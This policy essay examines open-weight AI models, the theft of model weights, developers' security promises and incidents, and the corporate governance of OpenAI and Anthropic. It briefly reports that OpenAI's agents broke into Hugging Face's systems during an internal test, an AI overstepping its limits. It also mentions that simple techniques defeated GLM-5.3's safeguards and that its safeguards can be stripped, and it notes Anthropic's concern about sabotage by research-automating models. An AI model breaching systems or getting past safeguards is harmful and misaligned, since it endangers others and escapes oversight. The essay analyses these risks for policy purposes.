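Some developers publish the model weights that RAND would have them spend heavily to protect. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) distinguishes these open-weight models from fully open-source ones, whose developers also publish the code and training data. Supporters of open weights argue that people who hold the weights don't depend on a company that may raise its prices, withdraw the model or read their data. They can also adapt the model to their own language or trade, and outside scientists can study its workings directly, including its safety problems, without asking the developer's permission. Supporters also argue that a world in which anyone can run a good model may be safer from abuses of power than one in which a few companies decide who gets to use it.

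Governments also make their own case for openness. In a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw listed responsible openness of AI models among the essentials. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of a 2025 House hearing on DeepSeek, a speaker warned that if China overtook the United States in open-weight models, it could end up leading the world's AI infrastructure. Openness also helps Chinese developers make up for a shortage of chips. The News reported the commission's view that an open ecosystem lets China innovate close to the frontier despite tight limits on computing power.

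For most models, these benefits probably outweigh the risks, but publication is permanent. If a developer discovers that a model on its own servers helps people make weapons, it can change the filters that day, but once it has published a model, it can fix only the next version.

Open-weight models are now close enough to the frontier to affect what a thief would gain. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 is the clearest case. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked it as the best open-weight model on an index of hacking ability, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete cyberattack tools without human help. Anthropic had announced the first model with that ability, Claude Mythos Preview, only five months before.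 Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in between 64% and 100% of the team's simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, but the American government's testing centre also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

GLM-5.3 also shows how one kind of loss can lead to another. According to the September advisory, Z.AI had by mid-2026 distilled billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as well as data from Claude. It is unclear how much of GLM-5.3's hacking ability came from this. But if a company distils a closed model and publishes the resulting model, abilities that the original developer had kept behind filters become permanently available to everyone.

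### American companies and Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They concluded that companies were choosing Chinese models because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones, and that American developers offered no comparable open alternative.

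IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes the three cases. Customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere had built its flagship model on one from Moonshot, and the public learned this only when an independent developer recognised it. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation of lawbreaking by the three companies in the parts of the report it reviewed.

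The chairmen compare the situation to that of Huawei, whose cheap telephone equipment spread through American networks before Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it and ZTE's. Models are harder to trace, because a company can download one, alter it, rename it and build it into another product. The comparison is only partly convincing, since DoorDash estimated that replacing one deeply embedded model would take six months but said it could drop most of the others almost immediately. The committees also accepted that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. The chairmen separately warn that ordinary tests may miss hidden behaviour in the model itself.

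*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) counts 12 recommendations. The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, require an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product, and build an American open-weight alternative. These measures mainly address dependence on China. The chairmen also warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Barring federal contractors from using the model won't stop a criminal from doing that. An American open-weight model of equal ability would raise the same problem unless its developer found safeguards that users could not remove.

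### Does theft make development less safe?

People who want better security for AI often argue that theft would make the development of AI less safe, as well as hurting the company that loses its model. The argument has four premises:

1. A thief could run the stolen model at scale.
2. The thief could remove the model's safeguards.
3. The theft would shrink the victim's lead.
4. A smaller lead would make the victim hurry, and so take less care.

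If the first two are true, the thief can do harm directly, and if the last two are true, the victim becomes more dangerous as well, though either pair could be true without the other.

The usual objection to the claim about scale is that a thief may not have enough chips. In an April 2026 report, the House Select Committee on China found that China still could not make advanced AI chips in the quantity or quality it wanted, and that its developers depended on foreign cloud computing. To take invented figures, if each copy of a stolen model needed 32 chips, a state that wanted 10,000 copies working on AI research would need 320,000, and a shortage might well prevent it. A criminal who wanted a single copy to break into companies could rent 32. The shortage is therefore a good reason to doubt that a thief could quickly match the victim's research effort, but it does little to rule out serious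 damage.

Few people dispute that a thief could remove the safeguards. It is less clear whether this would matter, since criminals can already download models that have weak safeguards and are only months behind. Mahmood testified to Congress in April 2026 that China's best models were about seven months behind America's in general, which is close to Barry's figure for hacking. The House chairmen wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month gap no longer held in cybersecurity, but their main evidence was that GLM-5.3 arrived five months after Mythos Preview, so the estimates differ by a month or two.

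On this view, stealing a frontier model mostly gives criminals capabilities months before they would have had them anyway. But those months can be valuable to defenders. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. A thief who had taken the model in April could have searched for the same weaknesses at the same time. Theft would also give a criminal much more than downloading an open model could if the publishers of the best open models restricted access to them. The chairmen cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

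Theft of a model can seriously reduce the victim's lead, but only temporarily, because the stolen model soon goes out of date. Suppose the thief is a developer eight months behind and both companies progress at the same speed. On the day of the theft, the victim's lead falls to zero. The victim then keeps improving its models while the stolen copy stays the same, so the lead grows by a month every month. After eight months, the thief's own models have caught up with the copy and the lead is back to eight months. Over that period, the lead averages four months instead of eight.

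This calculation assumes that the thief learns nothing from the stolen model, which is unlikely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them. The thief could also distil the model as much as it liked, because the victim would have no accounts to close, or use the model in its own research. Stolen insights could do more lasting damage. If a thief obtained improvements worth eight months of progress at the historical rate, it could train each later model with about half the computing power, at least until it would have found them itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights keep their value for years and others only for weeks. A single theft of weights therefore probably shortens the victim's lead by a few months, while a long-term spy in its research team could shorten it by much more.

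The least certain claim is that the victim would then hurry. An unnoticed theft can't make the victim hurry, at least until the thief releases something suspiciously good. A company that does discover a theft might rush out its next model to win back its lead, or it might slow down to repair its security. The theft could even make the thief more careful, because a developer that already has a copy of the leading model may feel less need to skip tests than one that is desperate to catch up. MiniMax's behaviour is weak evidence against this possibility, since it had a steady supply of Claude's answers and still chased Anthropic's next model within a day.

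## How well developers protect their models, and why not better

No developer publishes enough about its defences for an outsider to work out its security level. Outsiders have to rely on companies' promises, estimates from people close to the industry, and security incidents.

### Promises and estimates

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.AI) promised to invest in protecting their unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders. Weight security has since become a standard part of developers' safety practices, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). The table shows the 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and the 2026 positions of Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies revise these documents often.

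| Developer | What it has promised or recommended |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | To keep or improve protections meant to stop most attackers other than states |
| OpenAI | Security controls that rise with a model's abilities, with extra ones during development for a model at or approaching "Critical" |
| Google DeepMind | Recommended levels, from about SL2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks to about SL4 for models that could automate AI research |
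| Meta | At "High", access for a core research team only; at "Critical", access for a few experts, with protection against theft as far as is feasible and commercially practical |
| xAI | Security good enough to keep a motivated attacker who is not a state from stealing critical information about its models |
| Z.AI | The general promise it made in Seoul |

These promises are hard to compare because some specify an attacker, others specify a security level, and others give only a rule about access. Several are also too vague to test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework a score of zero for measurable security thresholds. The framework's developer had promised to make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors", but gave no number or date.

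OpenAI's promise is unusual because it covers a "Critical" model even if the company never releases it. But *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, found the details of the extra controls vague or missing. Several of the main Chinese developers publish the weights of their leading models, so they could promise to guard only their research and what they have not yet released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers have made no public commitment on security.

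Estimates of actual security are rough. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart put most frontier developers between the end of SL2 and a solid SL3, with a few starting on SL4 measures and some far behind. Researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies at broadly SL3. The difference may reflect real progress, but the two judgements come from different people, and neither is based on a published test. Attackers also improved over that year, so a company needed stronger security in 2026 to reach the same level.

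### What Anthropic's standard leaves out

Anthropic protects its most capable models under ASL-3, a standard on its own scale, not RAND's. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists ten of the controls, including limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems, a second employee's approval for access to weights, a ban on unapproved software on staff computers, and hourly logins for the most powerful accounts. According to the report, the aim is to stop most non-state attackers, including criminals and corporate spies. This aim excludes states with advanced hacking methods because stopping them would take more investment than Anthropic has so far managed.

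The standard also excludes many insiders. Until May 2025, the only ones it explicitly left out were highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic then excluded all insiders compromised by a state, along with all "sophisticated insiders". That term is misleading, because the risk report applies it to anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can ask for temporary access, whatever their skill. These are the employees best placed to take the weights. Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to the standard.

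Anthropic gave its reasons in the change log of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It was worried about biological attacks involving large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and it thought a trick for defeating the filters was more likely to give them that access than theft of the model's weights. It also thought few employees were capable of stealing the weights. For models that automate AI research, it was more concerned about sabotage by the model than about theft.

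The small number of capable employees is a fair point because a small group is easier to watch, but a foreign intelligence service needs to recruit only one of them. The point about filters is less convincing, since Anthropic can repair a filter but cannot recall stolen weights. The exclusion also makes it doubtful that Anthropic fully meets SL3, because RAND's definition of that level includes insiders. Requiring a second employee to approve access does help.

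Anthropic's framework separates what the company will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends roughly SL4 security for models that could replace the few experts able to design new biological weapons, and for models that could automate research in fields such as AI. For the latter, it also recommends controls that would bind every insider, including the chief executive. But Anthropic will not commit to following these recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones may set the pace, which is also why it withdrew its earlier promise to pause. Its own plan for models that automate research includes ambitious security projects, but no promise to reach SL4.

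One of those projects is a trial of isolated networks, of the kind SL5 requires. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that on May 5, 2026, the company moved the deadline for the first phase from mid-May to the end of September so that staff could work on ordinary security improvements. Early discussions had also made the company sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

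By October 19 it had built prototypes of its main working environments under extreme security and done real work in them to measure the loss of productivity. It had given less attention to the physical security they would need. It had also begun adding some of the controls to its everyday systems and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. This is more progress than readers of the May entry would have expected. But a successful prototype doesn't show that a whole research company could work that way, so the doubt about timing remains.

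Anthropic thinks its models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It aims to finish a "strong majority" of the ordinary security improvements by July 1, 2027. If both dates are right, the models will arrive some months before those improvements are in place.

### What has gone wrong so far

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. None seems to have come to light in the year since. The known incidents are less serious and happened in several different ways.

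In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The reported breach exposed company secrets rather than a model.

**Suppliers.** In April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic opened it to selected partners. The group could use the model but did not get its weights. According to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, Anthropic found no evidence that the group went beyond the contractor's systems.

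In October, AI agents run by Cathedral, a new security company, entered Anthropic's business systems through another firm's software in less than 12 hours. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity and that it cut off access the day Cathedral reported it. *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026) reports that Anthropic told reporters the intruders had not reached weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

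In March 2026 Anthropic misconfigured its publishing system and revealed information about Mythos Preview before it meant to. Later that month it accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Neither mistake released a model's weights, but attackers needed no special skill to benefit from them.

**Employees.** On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) reports that someone had wrapped it in toilet paper about two days earlier. Police arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9. OpenAI had added a camera to the room, and the FBI says the camera filmed the engineer checking behind the television.

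OpenAI saw no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). If the charge is true, the engineer was targeting conversations, but the criminal complaint does not explain what the recordings were for. Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

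A lack of public reports of stolen model weights is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen any. A state that took a model would want to keep it quiet, and the developer might not notice. Suppose, with invented figures, that you thought there was a 20% chance that a state had stolen a frontier model, and that one such theft in ten would become public. Finding no public report should lower your estimate only to about 18%. The lack of reports is stronger evidence against theft by criminals, who would be more likely to sell or publish what they took.

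### Do companies buy too little security?

People who worry about AI security often argue that developers will predictably protect their models less than they should. Strong protection costs money and slows research. The company bears nearly all of that burden, but much of the harm from a theft falls on others. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore spend too little on security.

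There is good evidence for the claim about cost. Thiergart warned that the extreme separation of information usual in American government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" in AI companies. Government clearances take too long, many of the technical staff are not American citizens, and few top engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. Anthropic's decision in May to postpone its trial of isolated networks also shows that security projects compete with one another for staff.

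The obvious objection is that developers need little outside pressure to protect their weights, because the weights are the most valuable thing they have. RAND calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation. For many companies the trained model is "the entire product", according to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they serve customers, and a competitor with a copy could sell the same service at almost no extra cost. Gekker and colleagues warn that a theft could endanger the developer's business. OpenAI's investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026, so a theft that took 5% off that value would cost them about $43 billion.

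This objection shows that developers have reason to buy a lot of security, but not that they will buy enough. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance of theft this year, and that a theft would cost the company $50 billion and everyone else $80 billion. A first set of measures costs $2 billion, including the delay to research, and cuts the chance to 5%. It saves the company an expected $2.5 billion, so the company buys it. A second set costs another $2 billion and cuts the chance from 5% to 3%. The company would save only an expected $1 billion, so it doesn't buy the second set, even though the expected saving to the company and everyone else together would be $2.6 billion.

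The developer's loss also depends on who the thief is. The developer still has its model after the weights are stolen, so it mainly loses money if somebody uses the copy to compete with it. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia could not sell a stolen model more cheaply than OpenAI, because it lacks the chips and the scale. It would probably use the model for something else. If a spy agency used the copy quietly for cyberattacks, the developer might not lose any customers. Developers therefore have a strong commercial reason to keep out rivals and extortionists, but a much weaker one to keep out intelligence services, whose use of the model could be far more harmful.

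Anthropic's standard fits the underinvestment argument, since it covers criminals and corporate spies but not the more capable states. But the standard would look the same if Anthropic cared equally about every attacker and had started with the ones it knew how to stop. It would help to know which affordable measures against states the company had considered and rejected. The underinvestment argument is probably right about protection against states, but it is weaker for attackers who would hurt the developer itself. It also doesn't establish how large the shortfall is.

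Developers could make security less burdensome by concentrating it where the risk is highest. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes starting with the riskiest internal models and protecting them well enough to stop at least OC4 attackers. Candidates include copies trained not to refuse anything, which developers use in safety tests, and models trained to deceive so that researchers can study them. Few people need these models and no customer does, so strict rules would disrupt less work. The essay also recommends that companies list and assess every internal model, because a variant that nobody plans to release may never go through the tests that would trigger stronger protection.

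### Secrecy against scrutiny

Some security measures also make it harder for anyone to check whether a company is being careful. Every three to six months, for example, Anthropic publishes a risk report that assesses the dangers of its models and leaves out sensitive details. All staff with regular clearance used to receive the full text. Anthropic changed this rule on July 8, 2026. It now has to give the full text to at least 200 employees, and other regular staff get a version with minimal deletions. The company explained that some information might be both important to the assessment and sensitive enough to restrict, especially as the company grew.

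The change matters because Anthropic relies on its employees as a check. Its framework requires an outside review when a report covers a model that has reached the threshold for automating AI research and important information has been deleted from the public version. The chief executive, the responsible scaling officer, the board or the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust decides whether the deleted information is important enough to require the review. According to the framework, the many employees who see the full text could object if that decision were wrong.

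A rough calculation suggests that limiting readers can make a leak much less likely while keeping a high chance that someone reports a serious flaw. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees, and each one who reads the full report has, independently of the others, a 1 in 2,000 chance of leaking it and a 1 in 100 chance of spotting and reporting a serious flaw. These figures are invented. If all 4,000 read it, the chance of a leak is about 86% and someone is almost certain to report the flaw. If only 200 read it, the chance of a leak falls to about 10%, and the chance that someone reports the flaw is still about 87%.

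The result depends on who the 200 are. If managers picked people who were reluctant to complain, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting the flaw, the chance that anyone would report it would be about 18%. Anthropic's framework sets a minimum number of readers but no rule for choosing them. Including staff from different teams and ranks, and some who had no part in writing the report, would make the new rule much more reassuring.

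Outside scrutiny also adds security risk, because testers of hacking ability often need a version of the model with weaker safeguards. After incidents in outside organisations' systems, Anthropic asked every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of security practices (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*). Careful testers can probably follow these practices easily, though small ones may struggle to afford them.

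The same conflict limits what the public can learn about security. Anthropic removes parts of its roadmap, partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections. That is sensible, but without those details readers cannot judge whether the protections are good. A trusted outsider could inspect the details and publish only a verdict, as financial auditors do. Anthropic's rules for external review are a step in this direction, since a reviewer can publicly criticize the deletions without revealing the deleted text.

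### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks explaining how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or copying by outsiders or staff. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a company could comply by promising SL2 and delivering it. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* counts both states among those that already require a published framework.

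The European Union's AI Act has a more direct rule. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but does not define "adequate". A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, asks signatories to specify which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Each company still has considerable freedom to decide how capable an insider it intends to stop.

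Under California's SB 53, theft of a frontier model's weights is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. A developer that had its best model stolen by a foreign intelligence service might therefore have no duty under that law to tell the state. The European code is stricter. Its signatories are expected to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days.

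*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls for better rules on sharing information after a different kind of incident. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own and had behaved unexpectedly during an internal test. Other companies could have used those five days to look for the same intruder in their own systems.

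### What governments could do

A government could require better security. Anthropic proposes a federal law that would require frontier developers to secure their whole development environment against outside and inside threats, test their defences regularly, and give a designated agency details on request. This would ease the problem of competition, because rivals under the same law would have to accept similar delays, but it would not bind developers abroad. How much it improved security would depend on the standard the agency enforced and on whether the agency could hire people able to judge developers' security.

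Governments could also pay part of the cost, which makes sense if much of the benefit goes to the public. Thiergart suggested that governments offer cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules to companies that reach a given security level, fund work on SL4 and SL5, and have intelligence agencies test companies' defences. Taxpayers may reasonably ask why they should subsidise companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Government help is easier to justify when it provides things that companies can't easily buy, such as warnings about foreign spies, faster vetting of staff, and simulated attacks by a team that knows how a state would carry them out.

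## Who controls a company that develops AI

A government can help pay for better security, but someone in the company still has to order it and accept the delay it causes. In an ordinary company, that person answers to the shareholders through the board. OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed this structure so that investors can't simply elect the directors they want. Most other leading developers have kept the ordinary structure or given a founder control.

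### Permission, duty and removal

Discussions of AI companies often confuse what directors are allowed to consider, what they are required to do, and who can remove them. A director may be allowed to put safety ahead of profit without being required to, and may be removed for trying to do so.

Public benefit status fairly clearly permits directors to put other people's safety first, but only weakly obliges them to, since they can largely decide how much weight each interest deserves. As Anthropic explained in 2023, stockholders still have the sole right to elect, remove and sue directors, and directors often receive part of their pay in shares.

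A company can also give up its status as a benefit corporation. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reports that xAI became a benefit corporation under Nevada law in April 2023, a month after its incorporation. xAI quietly dropped the status in May 2024, but a year later it still described itself in court as a benefit corporation. The public commitment probably did little to restrain xAI if the company could end it without the public noticing for a year.

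### OpenAI and control by a non-profit

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit. According to the Future of Life Institute, the founders at first thought this was the best way to develop artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work) while staying "unencumbered by profit incentives". A non-profit has no shareholders, so no investor could vote out its directors for being too cautious. But it also has no shares to sell, which makes it hard to pay for the large amount of computing power the work needs. In 2019 OpenAI created a profit-making arm to raise money. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, the non-profit would receive anything above it, and the non-profit's board controlled the whole business.

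The board used its control on November 17, 2023, when it dismissed Altman, the chief executive, for not being "consistently candid" with the directors. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, its main investor, according to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Investors also put the board under heavy pressure. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors behind the dismissal left, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

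OpenAI's directors had the legal power to remove the chief executive, and no court or shareholder vote reversed the dismissal. But the directors couldn't make the staff stay, and OpenAI could hardly have pursued any mission without its staff.

The reasons for Altman's dismissal are still disputed. An independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety, but Gioino writes that safety was reportedly one of the reasons. Former directors have since testified that Altman misled them. The trust and safety explanations may be connected, because a board that can't rely on what the chief executive tells it will struggle to judge whether a model is safe.

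In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit would exchange its control for shares and use them to fund separate charitable projects. OpenAI's leaders said they needed the change to attract more investment. Opponents published a letter, *Not For Private Gain*, asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. In May 2025 OpenAI's chairman announced that the non-profit would keep control.

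OpenAI completed a revised version of the plan in October 2025. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new public benefit corporation, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It may receive more if the company reaches a certain value. Stokel-Walker writes that, under a memorandum OpenAI signed with California's attorney general, the foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove every director of the company, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

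On paper, this is stronger protection than the directors of 2023 had. But most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so if the foundation replaced the company's directors, it would mostly be replacing its own directors. OpenAI has made some exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the foundation in September 2026, is a nonvoting observer on the company's board.

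The foundation also has money at stake. If a six-month delay reduced OpenAI's value by 5%, a $130 billion holding would lose $6.5 billion, about a quarter of what the foundation has committed to its initial work on health and AI resilience. Its directors could sincerely believe that this money would do more good than the delay. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the final settlement protected the mission better than earlier proposals, but she also said "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

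Musk, who had left OpenAI and later founded xAI, sued OpenAI over its move away from its charitable origins. On May 18, 2026, a federal jury ruled against him. The verdict left OpenAI's restructuring in place, so the attorneys general are now mainly responsible for enforcing the terms they agreed with the company.

### Anthropic and its trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. To protect its mission while still taking money from ordinary investors, they designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust into its first investment agreements and adopted the present form in 2023.

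Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of share, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes how the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised the trust a majority within four years. By October 2026 the board had seven seats, and the trust could fill four.

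Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting the company. They receive advance notice of certain major actions and can ask for information, though the company may withhold some of it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. In the six-month example, they couldn't order anyone to wait, but they could elect directors likely to insist on it and remove directors who refused.

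How well that works depends heavily on the trustees. The first five included Christiano and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND. The four serving in October 2026 were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees can consult specialists, but they have to recognize when they need advice and judge whether to believe it.

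A group entitled to elect most of a company's directors may also lack a board majority in practice. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, worked out who had elected each director as of October 7. Common shareholders had elected the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, the chief executive and president, and investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected three directors, but its fourth seat had been empty since a director resigned in May. If the three trust-elected directors had voted to hold back a model and the other three had voted to release it, Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the empty seat.

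A large enough majority of stockholders could also change the trust's powers without its consent, and the majority required was to grow as the trust gained power. But loops found no such override in the company's certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier critique, said Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. That complaint is hard to answer without knowing how many stockholders it would take to get rid of the trust.

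### What the listing changed

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides the company's common stock into five classes:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | One per share, but no more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
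| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of general votes, including elections of the directors whom the trust does not choose | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Election and removal of a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

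The main change is the founders' Class F share. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies roughly 17 billion shares in total. The seven founders therefore own about a tenth of the company. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave them with about 2% of the company between them, but they would still hold a majority of the general votes. Issuing more shares to the public doesn't reduce that majority.

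Outside investors have correspondingly little influence. In 2023 Anthropic created a board seat to represent later investors directly. Since the listing, the founders' share has decided the election of all three directors the trust doesn't choose. The prospectus warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally won't be able to affect the outcome of any vote.

The trust keeps its majority of the board, so the founders can't control the directors just by winning ordinary shareholder votes. But Mowshowitz, who read the whole filing, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That is a considerable change from 2023, when the design relied on a supermajority of stockholders to restrain the trustees. Public investors now have at most 49.9% of the general votes, so they can't overrule the trust alone in a general vote.

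Whether the change makes Anthropic safer depends on who is pushing for a quick release. If investors demand the release of a model before its faults are fixed, founders who want to wait no longer have much to fear from a shareholder revolt. But if the founders want to release the model and the trustees object, the founders may be able to overrule them with the staff's support. The listing has protected the company from impatient investors by making it depend more on the judgement of seven people, several of whom also help to run it.

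The founders' power isn't permanent. According to Lichtenberg, the Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has included fewer than three founders for 90 days. If most of the founders can't agree on a vote, their share follows the split among Class A votes. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that after the share disappears, the board will divide into three groups whose members serve staggered three-year terms. Even someone who could win every election would then normally need two elections to gain a majority of the board. The trust would have the most power in the company for as long as it kept its own share.

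For now, the founders also influence who becomes a director. KSL reports that Anthropic is using an exemption in Nasdaq's rules to put co-founder Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors. Companies listed on Nasdaq normally reserve that committee for people independent of management. The trust still makes the final choice for its own seats.

### Founders, parent companies and the Chinese developers

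Anthropic's founders have less formal power than Mark Zuckerberg, who holds about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. Meta has no trust that elects most of its directors, so Zuckerberg can decide who sits on the board. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, where a similar division of shares gives Musk significant voting power.

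A founder who controls a company can easily hold back a model. Zuckerberg could keep a dangerous one off the market for six months even if every other shareholder objected. But the directors who might object to a release owe their seats to the founder, so if the founder wants to release the model, the company's caution depends largely on the founder's judgement and on what staff are willing to report.

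Google DeepMind is part of Google. If its head wanted to delay a model, Google's management could overrule the decision or appoint someone else, and there would be no independent owner to appeal to. A rich parent company can accept a delay because it doesn't depend on the revenue from one model. But it may also want to use that model in several other products, so a delay would anger managers throughout the group.

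The Future of Life Institute describes DeepSeek, Z.AI and Alibaba Cloud as for-profit companies and mentions nothing like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation. Alibaba Cloud, like Google DeepMind, is one business within a large group. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund run by its founder, Liang Wenfeng. The Chinese government may have more influence than the shareholders in a serious dispute. Chinese officials have reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's best models, which suggests that they expect to be able to make such decisions themselves, though their reasons might have little to do with safety.

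### The Ben & Jerry's argument

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School doubt that any board set up to guard a company's mission can protect it from investors for long. The main example in their 2026 paper, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The independent directors chose their own successors, so Unilever couldn't easily remove them.

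According to Gioino, Unilever and the independent board of Ben & Jerry's kept their disagreements private until 2021, when the board refused to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and seven American states sold pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion. Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, though the dispute may not explain the whole fall. In 2022 Unilever overrode the board and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

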